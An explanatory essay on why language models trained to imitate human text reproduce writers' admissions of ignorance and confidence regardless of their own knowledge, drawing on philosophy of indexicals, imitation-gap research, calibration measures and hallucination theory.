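# Teaching language models to admit their own ignorance when human text records only the writer's

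## Whose ignorance the words "I don't know" report

A large language model learns to produce text by imitating a very large body of writing, most of it by people. People sometimes write that they don't know something, so a model learns to write this too. Suppose someone on a forum asks for the birthday of a stranger named Zdan, and a regular truthfully replies, "I don't know Zdan's birthday." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of why models state falsehoods, gives this sentence as an example of valid training text, along with "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1." A model can learn a date from the sentence about Mia Holdner. From the reply about Zdan, it can learn that one forum user doesn't know his birthday and how people word such a reply. The reply doesn't show whether Zdan's birthday appears elsewhere in the training text, where the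 model could have learned it.

Developers want a model to admit ignorance when it lacks an answer, because otherwise it tends to make something up, an error called hallucination. Training the model to imitate people who admit ignorance doesn't solve this, because their admissions depend on what they know rather than on what the model knows. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made this point in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that an assistant should be honest about its own level of knowledge, and that imitating "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough to achieve this.

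### What happens to "I" when a model copies it

Philosophers of language have an exact account of why copying changes the claim. "I" is an indexical, a word like "here", "now" or "tomorrow" whose reference depends on who utters it, where and when. *Demonstratives* (Kaplan, 1977) divides the meaning of such words into *character* and *content*. The character is the fixed rule that competent speakers have learned, which for "I" is that the word refers to whoever is speaking or writing. The content is what somebody says with the word on one occasion. Formally, a character is a function from contexts (a speaker, a time, a place) to contents.

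The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of Mary and John each saying "I am a philosopher." The sentence has the same character, or linguistic meaning, both times, but each speaker makes a claim about themselves. If only Mary is a philosopher, only her claim is true.

"I don't know Zdan's birthday" also makes a different claim depending on who says it. It refers to the forum user's knowledge when the user writes it and to the model's when a model outputs it in reply to a question. Training passes on the words and the rule for using them, but a sentence that was true of the user may be false of the model. The "I" refers to the model even though the model learned the sentence from somebody else. Kaplan notes that a man who believes he is another person still refers to himself when he says "I".

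When someone asks a model for a date and it replies "I don't know", they conclude that the model cannot supply the date and look elsewhere. That conclusion is right or wrong whether or not the model has a self. One can object that a program is not a speaker, so its "I" refers to nobody, but this has much less force here than it does when a model merely continues a forum thread. The objection has some force in that case because the "I" belongs to an invented forum user.

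### Four cases

For any question, the writer of the training text either knew the answer or did not, and the model either can answer or cannot. Imitation carries over the writer's way of responding to that kind of question, with these results:

| | The model can answer | The model cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer knew, and answered** | A correct answer | Overclaiming: an invented answer in a knowing tone |
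| **The writer did not know, and admitted it** | Underclaiming: a false admission of ignorance | A true admission of ignorance |

Overclaiming means answering as if one knew when one does not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

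Underclaiming means professing ignorance or doubt about something one could answer. A forum user who has never heard of Vänern, the largest lake in Sweden, may well reply "no idea" when asked which country it is in. A model underclaims if it gives the same reply because forum users often write that about obscure lakes, yet names Sweden in nearly every attempt when pressed for an answer.

Underclaiming is the easier of the two to miss, because it looks like modesty and says nothing false about the lake. In their main model of hallucination, Kalai and colleagues count both the correct answer and "I don't know" as valid responses to each question. That is sensible for a study of invented facts, but it means an underclaim can never be counted as an error.

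The table is only right if writers mean what they write, and sometimes they don't. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) points out that the formula "This foolish minister does not know", which is common in classical Chinese texts, was a courtesy. A model trained on those texts learns a form of politeness from the formula, which doesn't show what the writer actually knew.

### Where a model picks up its way of answering

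Training usually comes in stages. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text roughly as the training text would have gone on. Pretraining scores the model on how well its predictions match the text, regardless of whether it could have answered the forum question itself, so the model learns to imitate the writer's confidence along with the writer's words.

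The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are example answers, usually written by people or by another model, that show how an assistant ought to respond. The model still learns by imitation, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. An example can teach the model to guess if its writer knew something the model does not.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it according to the score each one receives. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts their ratings, or from a comparison with a known correct answer. Because the scored answers are the model's own, training can respond to what this particular model knows, provided the scoring rule gives different scores to a wrong guess and a true "I don't know".

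### What it means for a model to know something

Sorting replies into the four cases requires some way of establishing what a model knows. The probabilities a model assigns to its next word mix two kinds of uncertainty, as *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland, and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%. The low probability is a warning sign, because the question has one correct answer and the model has not settled on it. If the model instead writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5%, it may not lack any knowledge, since "landscapes" or "cities" would have fitted just as well. The uncertainty about the country comes from the model's ignorance, and more training can remove it, whereas even a well-informed reader would be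 unsure of the wording because text is unpredictable.

A cruder but more practical measure is to ask a model the same question several times, without a search engine or other outside help, and count the answer as known if the model gets it right most of the time. The line between the questions it can answer and those it cannot is its *knowledge boundary*. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this measure to five open models, using 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and questions in both Arabic and English. Each model answered each question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct, as weakly known from 25% upwards, and as unknown below that. With fresh answers, 98.9% of the "unknown" labels stayed the same but only 59.6% of the "weak" ones did, so the boundary is fairly stable for unknown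 facts and much less so for weakly known ones.

Such a map makes it possible to check whether a model says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Aijaz and colleagues looked only at facts that a model did not know in the language of the question. Meta's Llama-3.1 responded with "I don't know" or a similar hedge to 51.5% of those facts in Arabic and 5.0% in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic. If the models hedged simply because they lacked the answer, the two rates should be close, since they lacked it in both languages. Something other than ignorance must cause much of the difference, but these figures alone don't establish that the cause is imitation of the training text.

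The working measure depends on how one marks an admission of ignorance. Aijaz and colleagues never mark a hedged answer as correct, and they found that hedged answers containing the correct fact accounted for at most 0.21% of the unknown facts. Their check cannot detect when a model says only "I don't know" but would have answered correctly if pressed, so a model that underclaims can be mistaken for one that doesn't know the answer.

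A model may also fail on one phrasing of a question and succeed on another. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies such facts as "prompt-sensitive known knowledge". Eight attempts at a single phrasing will therefore miss some facts the model knows.

Repeated asking can also miss facts that are reflected in a model's internal activity but never appear in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the models' internal activity. They measured knowledge as the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct one scored higher. By this measure, the classifier's scores showed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than scores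 from the models' output probabilities. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

Whether a model "knows" an answer it never gives depends partly on how we define knowing. An answer the model never gives doesn't help the person asking, which is a good reason to keep the count of correct answers as the working measure, even though it understates what the model has stored.

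### Unknown to me, unknown to anyone, unanswerable

In ordinary talk, "I don't know" can cover three situations. The answer may be unknown to this speaker, as with Zdan's birthday. It may be unknown to everyone, as with whether there is life in other galaxies. Or the question may not be answerable as asked. Nobody can say in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, because she won only two.

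*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* formally distinguishes knowledge that one model lacks from knowledge that everyone lacks. A fact is unknown to a specific model if people know it but, for every phrasing *q* of the question, the model's probability *P*(*a* | *q*) of giving the correct answer *a* stays below some threshold ε. A fact is unknown regardless of the model if no correct pair of question and answer is available to humans.

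Copying a human's sentence goes wrong when it reports the writer's own ignorance, because that is the only case in which the sentence's truth depends on who produces it. "Nobody knows whether there is life in other galaxies" contains no "I", so if it is true when an astronomer writes it, it is true when a model repeats it the same day. The same goes for a correction such as "Curie won only two prizes".

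Whether "nobody knows" is true also depends on when it is said. A model that repeats the sentence ten years after it was written makes a claim about the later date, by which time somebody may have found out. Kaplan discusses a similar case, the message "I am not here now" on a telephone answering machine, where "now" means the moment of playback, not the moment of recording.

Tests of whether models abstain, meaning decline to answer because they lack the knowledge, mostly depend on the question and not on which model is answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective matters and outdated information. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) objects that this benchmark classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A very hard mathematics problem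 has an answer, so it counts as answerable even for a model that cannot solve it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes several such benchmarks for using the same categories whichever model is tested. A good score therefore shows that a model can recognize questions nobody could answer, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

Researchers have mixed expressions of personal and general ignorance for some years. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) detected uncertainty by comparing a model's output with sixteen reference sentences, including "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate", "We do not know" and "I'm not sure". Of the sixteen, only "I'm not sure" has "I" as its subject.

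### Calibration and discrimination

A model can also state its confidence in an answer, and how useful that is depends on two separate properties. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often answers given at that confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Weather forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Forecaster A announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. A is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of those days, but A's forecasts are useless for deciding on which day to carry an umbrella. Forecaster B announces 60% on five of the days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. B is also perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts show which days are more likely to be wet.

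A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC. It is the fraction of all pairs of one wet day and one dry day in which the wet day had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is therefore 1. Three wet and seven dry days make 21 pairs. All of A's pairs are ties, so A scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. B gets 15 pairs right and ties on 6, so B scores 18/21, or about 0.86.

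Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe an equivalent language model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate at all between its right and wrong answers, so it has no basis for choosing which questions to decline. If it declines at random, it loses correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so the answers it still gives are no more reliable than before. The paper distinguishes both calibration and discrimination from faithful uncertainty, which is the agreement between the doubt a model expresses about an answer and its internal uncertainty about that answer.

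Discrimination without calibration is less of a handicap. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 80% before every dry one, the forecasts for dry days are far too high, but anyone who notices the pattern can read 80% as "dry" and plan accordingly. Forecaster A makes the same announcement every morning, so reinterpreting it can't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

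## Why imitation carries over the writer's confidence

A model that predicts human text as well as it can will admit ignorance about as often as a human writer would at the same point in the text, whether or not the model has the answer.

### From human text to copied confidence

In pretraining, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that 30% of the replies to a certain kind of question are "I don't know" and the rest give an answer. A model that gives "I don't know" a 30% probability has an average penalty of 0.61. At 5% the average penalty is 0.93, and at 90% it is 1.64. The penalty is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency in the text. If the model knew none of the answers, honesty would require it to say "I don't know" every time, but training would penalize this heavily because 70% of the human replies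 give an answer.

Second, a writer's reply depends on both the visible text, *c* (for context), and private knowledge that the text leaves out, *h* (for hidden). A forum thread shows the question about Zdan's birthday but not whether the person about to reply went to school with him.

The third step is a rule of probability. A model that cannot see *h* can do no better than average over the possibilities, weighting each one by how likely it is in that context:

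*p*(IDK | *c*) = Σₕ *p*(*h* | *c*) × *p*(IDK | *c*, *h*)

IDK stands for "I don't know", and Σₕ sums over everything the writer might or might not know. Suppose that 80% of the people who reply to birthday questions know the date, and 5% of those who do write "I don't know" anyway to protect somebody's privacy. Of the 20% who don't know the date, 90% admit it and the rest guess. The chance of an "I don't know" is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22.

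The sum uses only numbers about the people who reply, not the chance that the model would get the date wrong. The result is therefore 22% whether the model has read Zdan's birth certificate or has never come across him.

The people who reply to a question are also a skewed sample of those who read it. Someone who has no idea when Zdan was born will usually scroll past the question, and an encyclopedia author who can't find a date will often leave it out without comment. Text therefore tends to contain fewer admissions of ignorance than its readers and writers could have made, and a model that imitates the text picks up the same imbalance.

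### Guessing what the writer knew

Averaging doesn't necessarily make a model's reply cautious, because the model draws a single reply from the averaged probabilities. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report on using models of expert behaviour to choose actions, explains that drawing an action this way gives the same results as first drawing a value for the hidden variable and then doing what the expert would do if that value were true. When a model gives 9 May as Zdan's birthday, it behaves as if it had first guessed that the writer knew him and that this was the right date, and had then written the reply of someone who knew this all along.

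The equivalence is about how often each output occurs. It doesn't show that a neural network goes through these two steps internally. This makes little difference to the reader, who in either case gets a guess phrased with the confidence of someone who wasn't guessing.

The failure also produces no error message. Developers can try to put everything the writer knew into the context, but if they overlook something, the model guesses at it and continues in the same tone.

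A model can have this problem even when it sees everything the writer saw. Suppose bookkeepers do small sums in their heads and use a calculator only for large ones. A model that imitates them will call its calculator tool for the same sums, although it may be worse at mental arithmetic and need the tool more often. The model has all the figures in its context but lacks the ability to work out what follows from them, a kind of ignorance known as *logical uncertainty*.

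Letter counting is a real example of this. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give the number if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning first, goes through the word letter by letter and counts reliably. People who can spell have no reason to answer such a question with "I don't know", so human text contains few examples of that answer.

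### The imitation gap

The same problem is easier to see in software agents trained in simulated worlds. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *imitation gap* for the difference between what a teacher does and what a learner with less information does when it imitates that teacher.

They illustrate this with a lighthouse problem. A learner stands in the middle of a strip of squares numbered from −*N* to *N*, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher sees the whole strip and walks straight to the goal. The learner sees only nearby squares, so it should pick a side, walk until that end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. The teacher never searches like this, and from any square in the middle it steps left half the time and right the other half. A learner that matches this average steps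 left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end.

The number of extra steps the imitator takes grows quickly with the length of the strip. If the strip runs from −20 to 20 and the learner can see one square ahead, the teacher needs 20 steps. A learner that picks a side and searches needs 39 on average. The imitator needs 381 on average, 361 of which it spends on a random walk before it gets 19 squares away from where it started.

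Weihs and colleagues generalize the example by proving that a learner that imitates perfectly matches the teacher's average behavior across all the situations the learner can't tell apart. This is the same formula as the one for "I don't know", with steps to the left or right in place of words.

Another of their examples comes closer to admitting ignorance because it includes a safe option. An agent faces four doors. The first always yields 1 point, but it opens with a code that the agent would have to learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one yields 2 points and two subtract 2 points each. The teacher knows which door yields 2 points and always opens it, so it never touches the first door. An agent that imitates the teacher opens one of the other three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Saying "I don't know" resembles opening the first door, as it is a modest,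 safe choice that somebody who knows the answer has no reason to make.

The same goes for looking things up. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of an old puzzle in which one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger first. If listening is perfectly reliable, an agent that listens ends up with 9 points, ignoring a small discount for delay. An agent that imitates an expert averages −45 points, because the expert already knows where the tiger is and never demonstrates listening.

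Human text contains many sentences like "I don't know" and "let me check", so a language model learns to write them. But imitation doesn't teach the model when to write them, because the examples occur where the writer lacked knowledge, and the gaps in the model's knowledge may be elsewhere.

One recent training method creates an imitation gap between two copies of the same language model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this method, called *on-policy self-distillation*, for mathematical problems. One copy, the learner, writes a solution. The other copy, the teacher, is given the reference solution and assigns its own probabilities to each successive piece of the learner's solution. Training moves the learner towards those probabilities. At the start, the two copies differ only in that the teacher has the reference solution.

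The results are mixed. The paper that introduced the method reported accuracy at or above that of reinforcement learning while the model generated far less text. Later work found losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering. Robert and Qader warn that a teacher with too much information can lead the learner to memorize shortcuts it cannot use once the solution is unavailable. They also discuss other causes, such as a training signal that narrows the range of solutions the model tries, so the imitation gap alone may not account for the full 17%.

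### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

A wrong first answer can make the next one worse. Ortega and colleagues explain why with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks one at random, since the expert opened each box half of the time. But if it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the correct probability is still one half.

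The same thing can happen with birthdays. In the forum example, 78% of replies contain a date, and 76 of those 78 percentage points come from people who know it. So when a reply contains a date, there is a 97% chance that its writer knows it. This inference is sound for a human reply, but a date the model drew at random is no evidence that anybody knew it. The text looks the same in both cases, so if the user then asks "Are you sure?", a model that merely predicts the continuation will answer like a writer who almost certainly knew.

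The remedy in theory is to treat the model's own output as an *intervention*, a term from the study of cause and effect for something imposed from outside. An intervention can have consequences, but it is no clue to what came before it. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the agent then observes. When the expert acts, the probability of θ is proportional to

*P*(θ) × *P*(*a* | θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*).

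When the model acts, the middle factor has to go, because the model chose *a* without knowing θ.

Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on five simulated slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who usually played the best machine, but it was not told which one that was. With the first rule, it tended to repeat its own earlier choices, and in two of the three published runs it settled on a bad machine. With the second rule, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show how a learner can reinforce its own mistake even while receiving evidence against it.

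Training a model to follow the second rule is harder. The method needs an expert who can say what they would have done in a situation the model created, and old text cannot supply that. The researchers who proposed the method called learning from recordings alone an open problem in 2021. Adding the model's own writing to the training text doesn't help either, because retraining on it only confirms the model's biases.

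They also say the problem is minor when the conversation reveals the hidden fact, because the two rules then give nearly the same result. For example, the model is unlikely to mislead itself if a user pastes in Zdan's birth certificate.

### Birthdays that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues work out how often a language model that imitates well would make things up in a simplified world they call the Arbitrary Facts model. Each question *c* has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, so no pattern connects one answer with another. For birthdays, the set contains 365 dates. The training text gives the correct answer with probability α and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α, where α may differ from question to question. The text never contains a false answer, so any falsehood the language model produces must come from the way it learns.

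Their result depends on the *singleton rate*, *sr*, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. "I don't know" does not count as an answer. A less famous person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, while Einstein's appears many times.

Facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often new text will contain facts the model has never seen, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a biologist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The biologist can estimate that about a fifth of the butterflies still flying belong to species not yet caught. In the same way, a high singleton rate means that many answers in further text of the same kind would be new to the model.

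For birthdays, the theorem puts a lower limit on the share of a model's replies that are false:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The limit holds with a probability of at least 99% for any method of learning from the *N* examples. If the singleton rate (*sr*) is 20% and there are a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the limit is roughly 19% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 percentage points, which makes the limit useless. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, an empirical study of an earlier version of the theorem, Miao and Kearns (2025) also treat the theorem's small correction terms as negligible for realistic amounts of data, so the error rate depends mainly on the singleton rate and δ.

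The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in the probabilities a model gives to whole replies, not in the confidence it states in words. For replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the kind of text it trained on. If the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty, so pretraining tends to push δ towards zero.

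A small δ is a weak requirement, so the theorem does not assume an especially good model. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a model can pass a coarse calibration check by giving every statement the same probability, like the forecaster who announces 30% every morning.

The main idea of the proof is that if the training text never gives Zdan's birthday, nothing in it bears on the date. His birthday might as well be picked at random after training ends, so no learning method can have better than a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly.

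Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that comes close to this limit and can be thought of as the ideal imitator. It memorizes every answer in its training text. On every question, it outputs "I don't know" with the same probability as the writers, 1 − α. When it does answer a question whose answer was not in the training text, it picks one of the possible answers at random.

They leave α open. The following figures are an illustration and not a result from their paper. If writers answer 70% of birthday questions, whoever the question is about, the ideal imitator replies as follows:

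| | Dates in its training text | Dates not in its training text |
|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know"** | 30% | 30% |
| **Correct date** | 70% | 0.2% |
| **Wrong date** | 0% | 69.8% |

The wrong dates come to 0.7 × 364/365, or 69.8%. "I don't know" is equally common in both columns, so the user can't tell from it whether the model has the answer. Imitating the writer's confidence makes the model overclaim in the right-hand column and underclaim in the left-hand one.

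The model's probabilities, however, differ sharply between the two columns. The ideal imitator gives the date a probability of 70% if it has seen it, and gives each of 365 dates about 0.2% if it hasn't. Anyone who can inspect these probabilities can see the model's ignorance, but imitation doesn't teach the model to put it into words.

Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect copy of the training distribution would make no errors, because in their simplified setting all the training text is true. Such a copy would need an impractical amount of data. A model can learn from a modest amount of text that people usually answer birthday questions with a date, but it can learn each person's birthday only from text that states it. It therefore learns to answer like people who know the date long before it has learned the dates themselves.

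The theorem does not cover everything that models make up. The earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), notes that references to books and articles rarely occur just once in training text, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent them. It also acknowledges that a document containing several facts might make a model less prone to error than the theory assumes. The theorem does not make falsehoods unavoidable for every system, either. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it predicts human text poorly.

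### Do writers and models lack the same answers?

The table above assumes that writers answer 70% of questions about anyone's birthday, whether or not the person is famous. This is unrealistic and may overstate the case against imitation. Few people know obscure facts, and a model is least likely to have learned them. If writers say "I don't know" mainly about obscure facts, a model that copies them will say it mainly when it lacks the answer.

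Suppose that half of all questions are about famous people and writers answer 95% of them, while the other half are about obscure people and writers answer 40%. Suppose also that the model has learned all the dates for the famous people and none for the obscure ones. By imitating the writers, it outputs "I don't know" for 5% of the questions it can answer and 60% of those it can't. About 92% of its admissions of ignorance are then correct. "I don't know" separates unknown dates from known ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for the table above. Imitated doubt can therefore be a useful sign of the model's ignorance, even though it doesn't depend on what the model knows.

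The model in this example still invents a date for 40% of the obscure people. The theorem allows for such differences because α can vary. If writers answered fewer obscure questions, there would be fewer singletons and the lower limit on errors would fall. It would reach zero only if writers never answered questions that were missing from the model's training text, and a high singleton rate is evidence that they often answer such questions.

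Writers also may not express more uncertainty about obscure subjects, because people who know nothing about a subject seldom write about it. An obituary in a local newspaper may be the only text that gives a certain person's birthday, and its author, who has probably asked the family, states the date without hedging. But in forums, people sometimes do reply that they have no idea. Whether writers express more doubt about obscure subjects therefore depends on the kind of text, and a model trained on many kinds may learn one habit for forum replies and another for obituaries.

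Even when writers express doubt, what they don't know may differ from what the model doesn't know. Most people know their neighbours' names and the opening hours of the nearest bakery, and a model may know neither. A model that has read a great deal can also answer specialist questions that most forum users can't, and copying their doubt then makes it understate what it knows. Weihs and colleagues found in a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse problem that a learner did better the closer its teacher's field of view was to its own. This fits the objection, since imitation causes less harm when the person imitated lacks roughly the same information. But it gives no reason to think that the writers of a large body of text share any particular model's gaps in knowledge.

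An experiment could test whether a model says "I don't know" because a topic is obscure or because it lacks the answer. It would use questions that are equally obscure to writers, only some of which the model has learned to answer. A model that only copies writers' doubt about obscure topics should say "I don't know" equally often whether or not it has learned the answer, while one that draws on its own knowledge should say it more often when it hasn't. Experiments on pretrained models, including one trained on classical Chinese, offer some evidence, but we can't tell from the argument about imitation alone how much writers' doubt overlaps with the model's ignorance.

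### Supplying what the writer knew

The formula suggests fixing this by putting everything the writer drew on into the context, which would leave no hidden *h* to average over. The learner in the lighthouse problem, for example, would have no difficulty if it could see the whole strip.

Imitation can still succeed when the expert saw more than the learner, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when it does. In the paper's example, a program learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway, but the drone cannot see the tail lights of the car in front, which the human drivers react to. In a simple numerical version, the drivers always score 1, while a program that copies them as closely as the footage allows scores 0.5 on average.

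The tail light is a problem because it affects both what the driver does and how well that turns out. If it affected the result only through the driver's action, the imitator could safely ignore it. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact test on a diagram of what causes what. The diagram alone guarantees that the imitator will match the expert's results if and only if the information available to it is enough to block every such hidden link between the action and the result.

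By this test, a forum user's chattiness is harmless because it changes how they word a reply but not whether the date is right. How well they know Zdan does matter, because it determines both whether they give a date and whether that date is correct. A developer would have to supply this kind of information.

A model can often be given the information it needs to answer a single question. If the context includes Zdan's obituary, the model can read the date there, as a human writer would. Search tools work by adding such documents to the context. But Kalai and colleagues caution that a search may find nothing useful, that the model must then either guess or abstain, and that most benchmarks favour guessing.

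The remedy is impractical for pretraining as a whole, because nobody can label each of billions of sentences with what its author had read, seen or heard. Partial information, such as the author's profession or the type of publication, narrows the range of possible *h* but doesn't determine it. A note that the author is a doctor makes a confident medical answer easier to predict, but it also makes the model more likely to invent a confident answer when it lacks the medical knowledge.

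### Larger models and more text

Part of the problem should disappear as models grow. A model that calculates and reasons better has less logical uncertainty, as the contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on letter counting suggests. More training text also includes facts that the model would otherwise not have seen.

Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions remain unanswerable whatever the model's size, and a larger model still lacks what the writer left out. Ortega and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a model that takes its own actions as evidence. If a hidden variable influenced the expert it imitates, the model stays biased no matter how flexible it is or how much data it gets.

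An ideal imitator says "I don't know" as often as the writers do, however much training text it has seen. In the earlier example, writers answer 70% of all birthday questions, so the model says "I don't know" 30% of the time. If it has seen half of the dates, it gives a wrong date to 35% of all questions and says "I don't know" to 15% although it has the answer. If more training text raises the share of dates it has seen to 90%, wrong dates fall to 7%, but false admissions of ignorance rise to 27%.

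## What pretrained models do with the doubts in their training text

Written admissions of ignorance are a poor record even of what their writers didn't know. People who don't know an answer usually write nothing, and people who do know it often hedge out of politeness or habit.

### People who don't know rarely reply

In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (Armstrong, 2023), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Stuart Armstrong asked ChatGPT to write reviews of nonexistent films by fictional characters known for their honesty, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. ChatGPT wrote the reviews as if Spock had watched the films, although an honest Spock should say he has never heard of them.

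Armstrong's explanation is that people scroll past questions about films they haven't seen, just as forum users who don't know Zdan's birthday scroll past questions about it. People also rarely ask about films that don't exist, so the training text contains few replies in which someone doubts that a film is real.

Suppose 1,000 people read a forum question about a film, and 50 of them have seen it. Twenty of those 50 reply with an opinion, and five of the other 950 reply that they haven't seen it. Although 95% of the readers had no answer, only 20% of the replies say so. A model trained on such threads learns to reproduce the 20% rate, because the 945 people who hadn't seen the film and didn't reply left no text.

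Several readers of the post objected that the request implies that the film exists. Anyone asked to write Spock's review of an invented book called "Warp Drives for Dummies" would take this as an invitation to make something up. This is a good objection to the film reviews, but it is weaker against Armstrong's other example. ChatGPT would not invent details about a single imaginary website, but it did when he asked it to compare that website with another imaginary one, even though a request for a comparison doesn't ask for fiction. Still, these few replies came from a model that had already had further training, so they illustrate Armstrong's explanation but don't test it on a base model.

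### People who do know often hedge

Linguists have long known that people hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research to argue that models should express uncertainty more as people do. Speakers hedge more when they address someone of higher rank, such as a manager, teacher or parent. They also hedge more when the consequences are serious and when they want to limit the blame if they are wrong. An employee who is certain that the boss has made a mistake may still write "you might want to check the total".

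Listeners partly correct for speakers who express doubt to soften bad news. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although both conditions were equally common, presumably because they assumed the speaker was being tactful. But this correction depends on knowing the situation, and text often leaves out who was writing to whom and what was at stake.

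On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, people express doubt more often when answering questions than when asking them. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted phrases in the Stack Exchange text of the Pile, a popular collection of pretraining text. "It could be" and "maybe it's" occurred 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. But "I'm sure" and "it must be" occurred 104 times in answers and 280 times in questions.

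When the researchers read a sample of these posts, they found people using "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People who answered often used "I think" to correct someone politely, as in "I think you meant to write". People asking questions have fewer occasions to suggest that "it could be" something, so the figures don't show that ignorance makes people sound certain. But a model that learns from these posts will still associate many phrases of doubt with people who have an answer.

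Zhou and colleagues also tested whether such phrases affect a model's answers. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, trivia questions followed by the opening words of a reply. It answered 42% correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% after doubtful openings and 40% after confident ones. One would expect this if the model had learned that people with answers tend to hedge. However, most of the gap came from openings with verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true, so the habits of Stack Exchange users may explain only part of it. The researchers also chose the openings, so the experiment doesn't show when GPT-3 would hedge without being given a hedged opening.

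### How doubt varies with the kind of text

Conventions also differ between kinds of writing. Ulmer and colleagues searched 10,000 news articles, 1,000 arXiv papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 Project Gutenberg books for words and percentages that express confidence or doubt, and found that the mix varied considerably between the four. News articles contained "100" exceptionally often, frequently in quotations from people who said they were absolutely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers.

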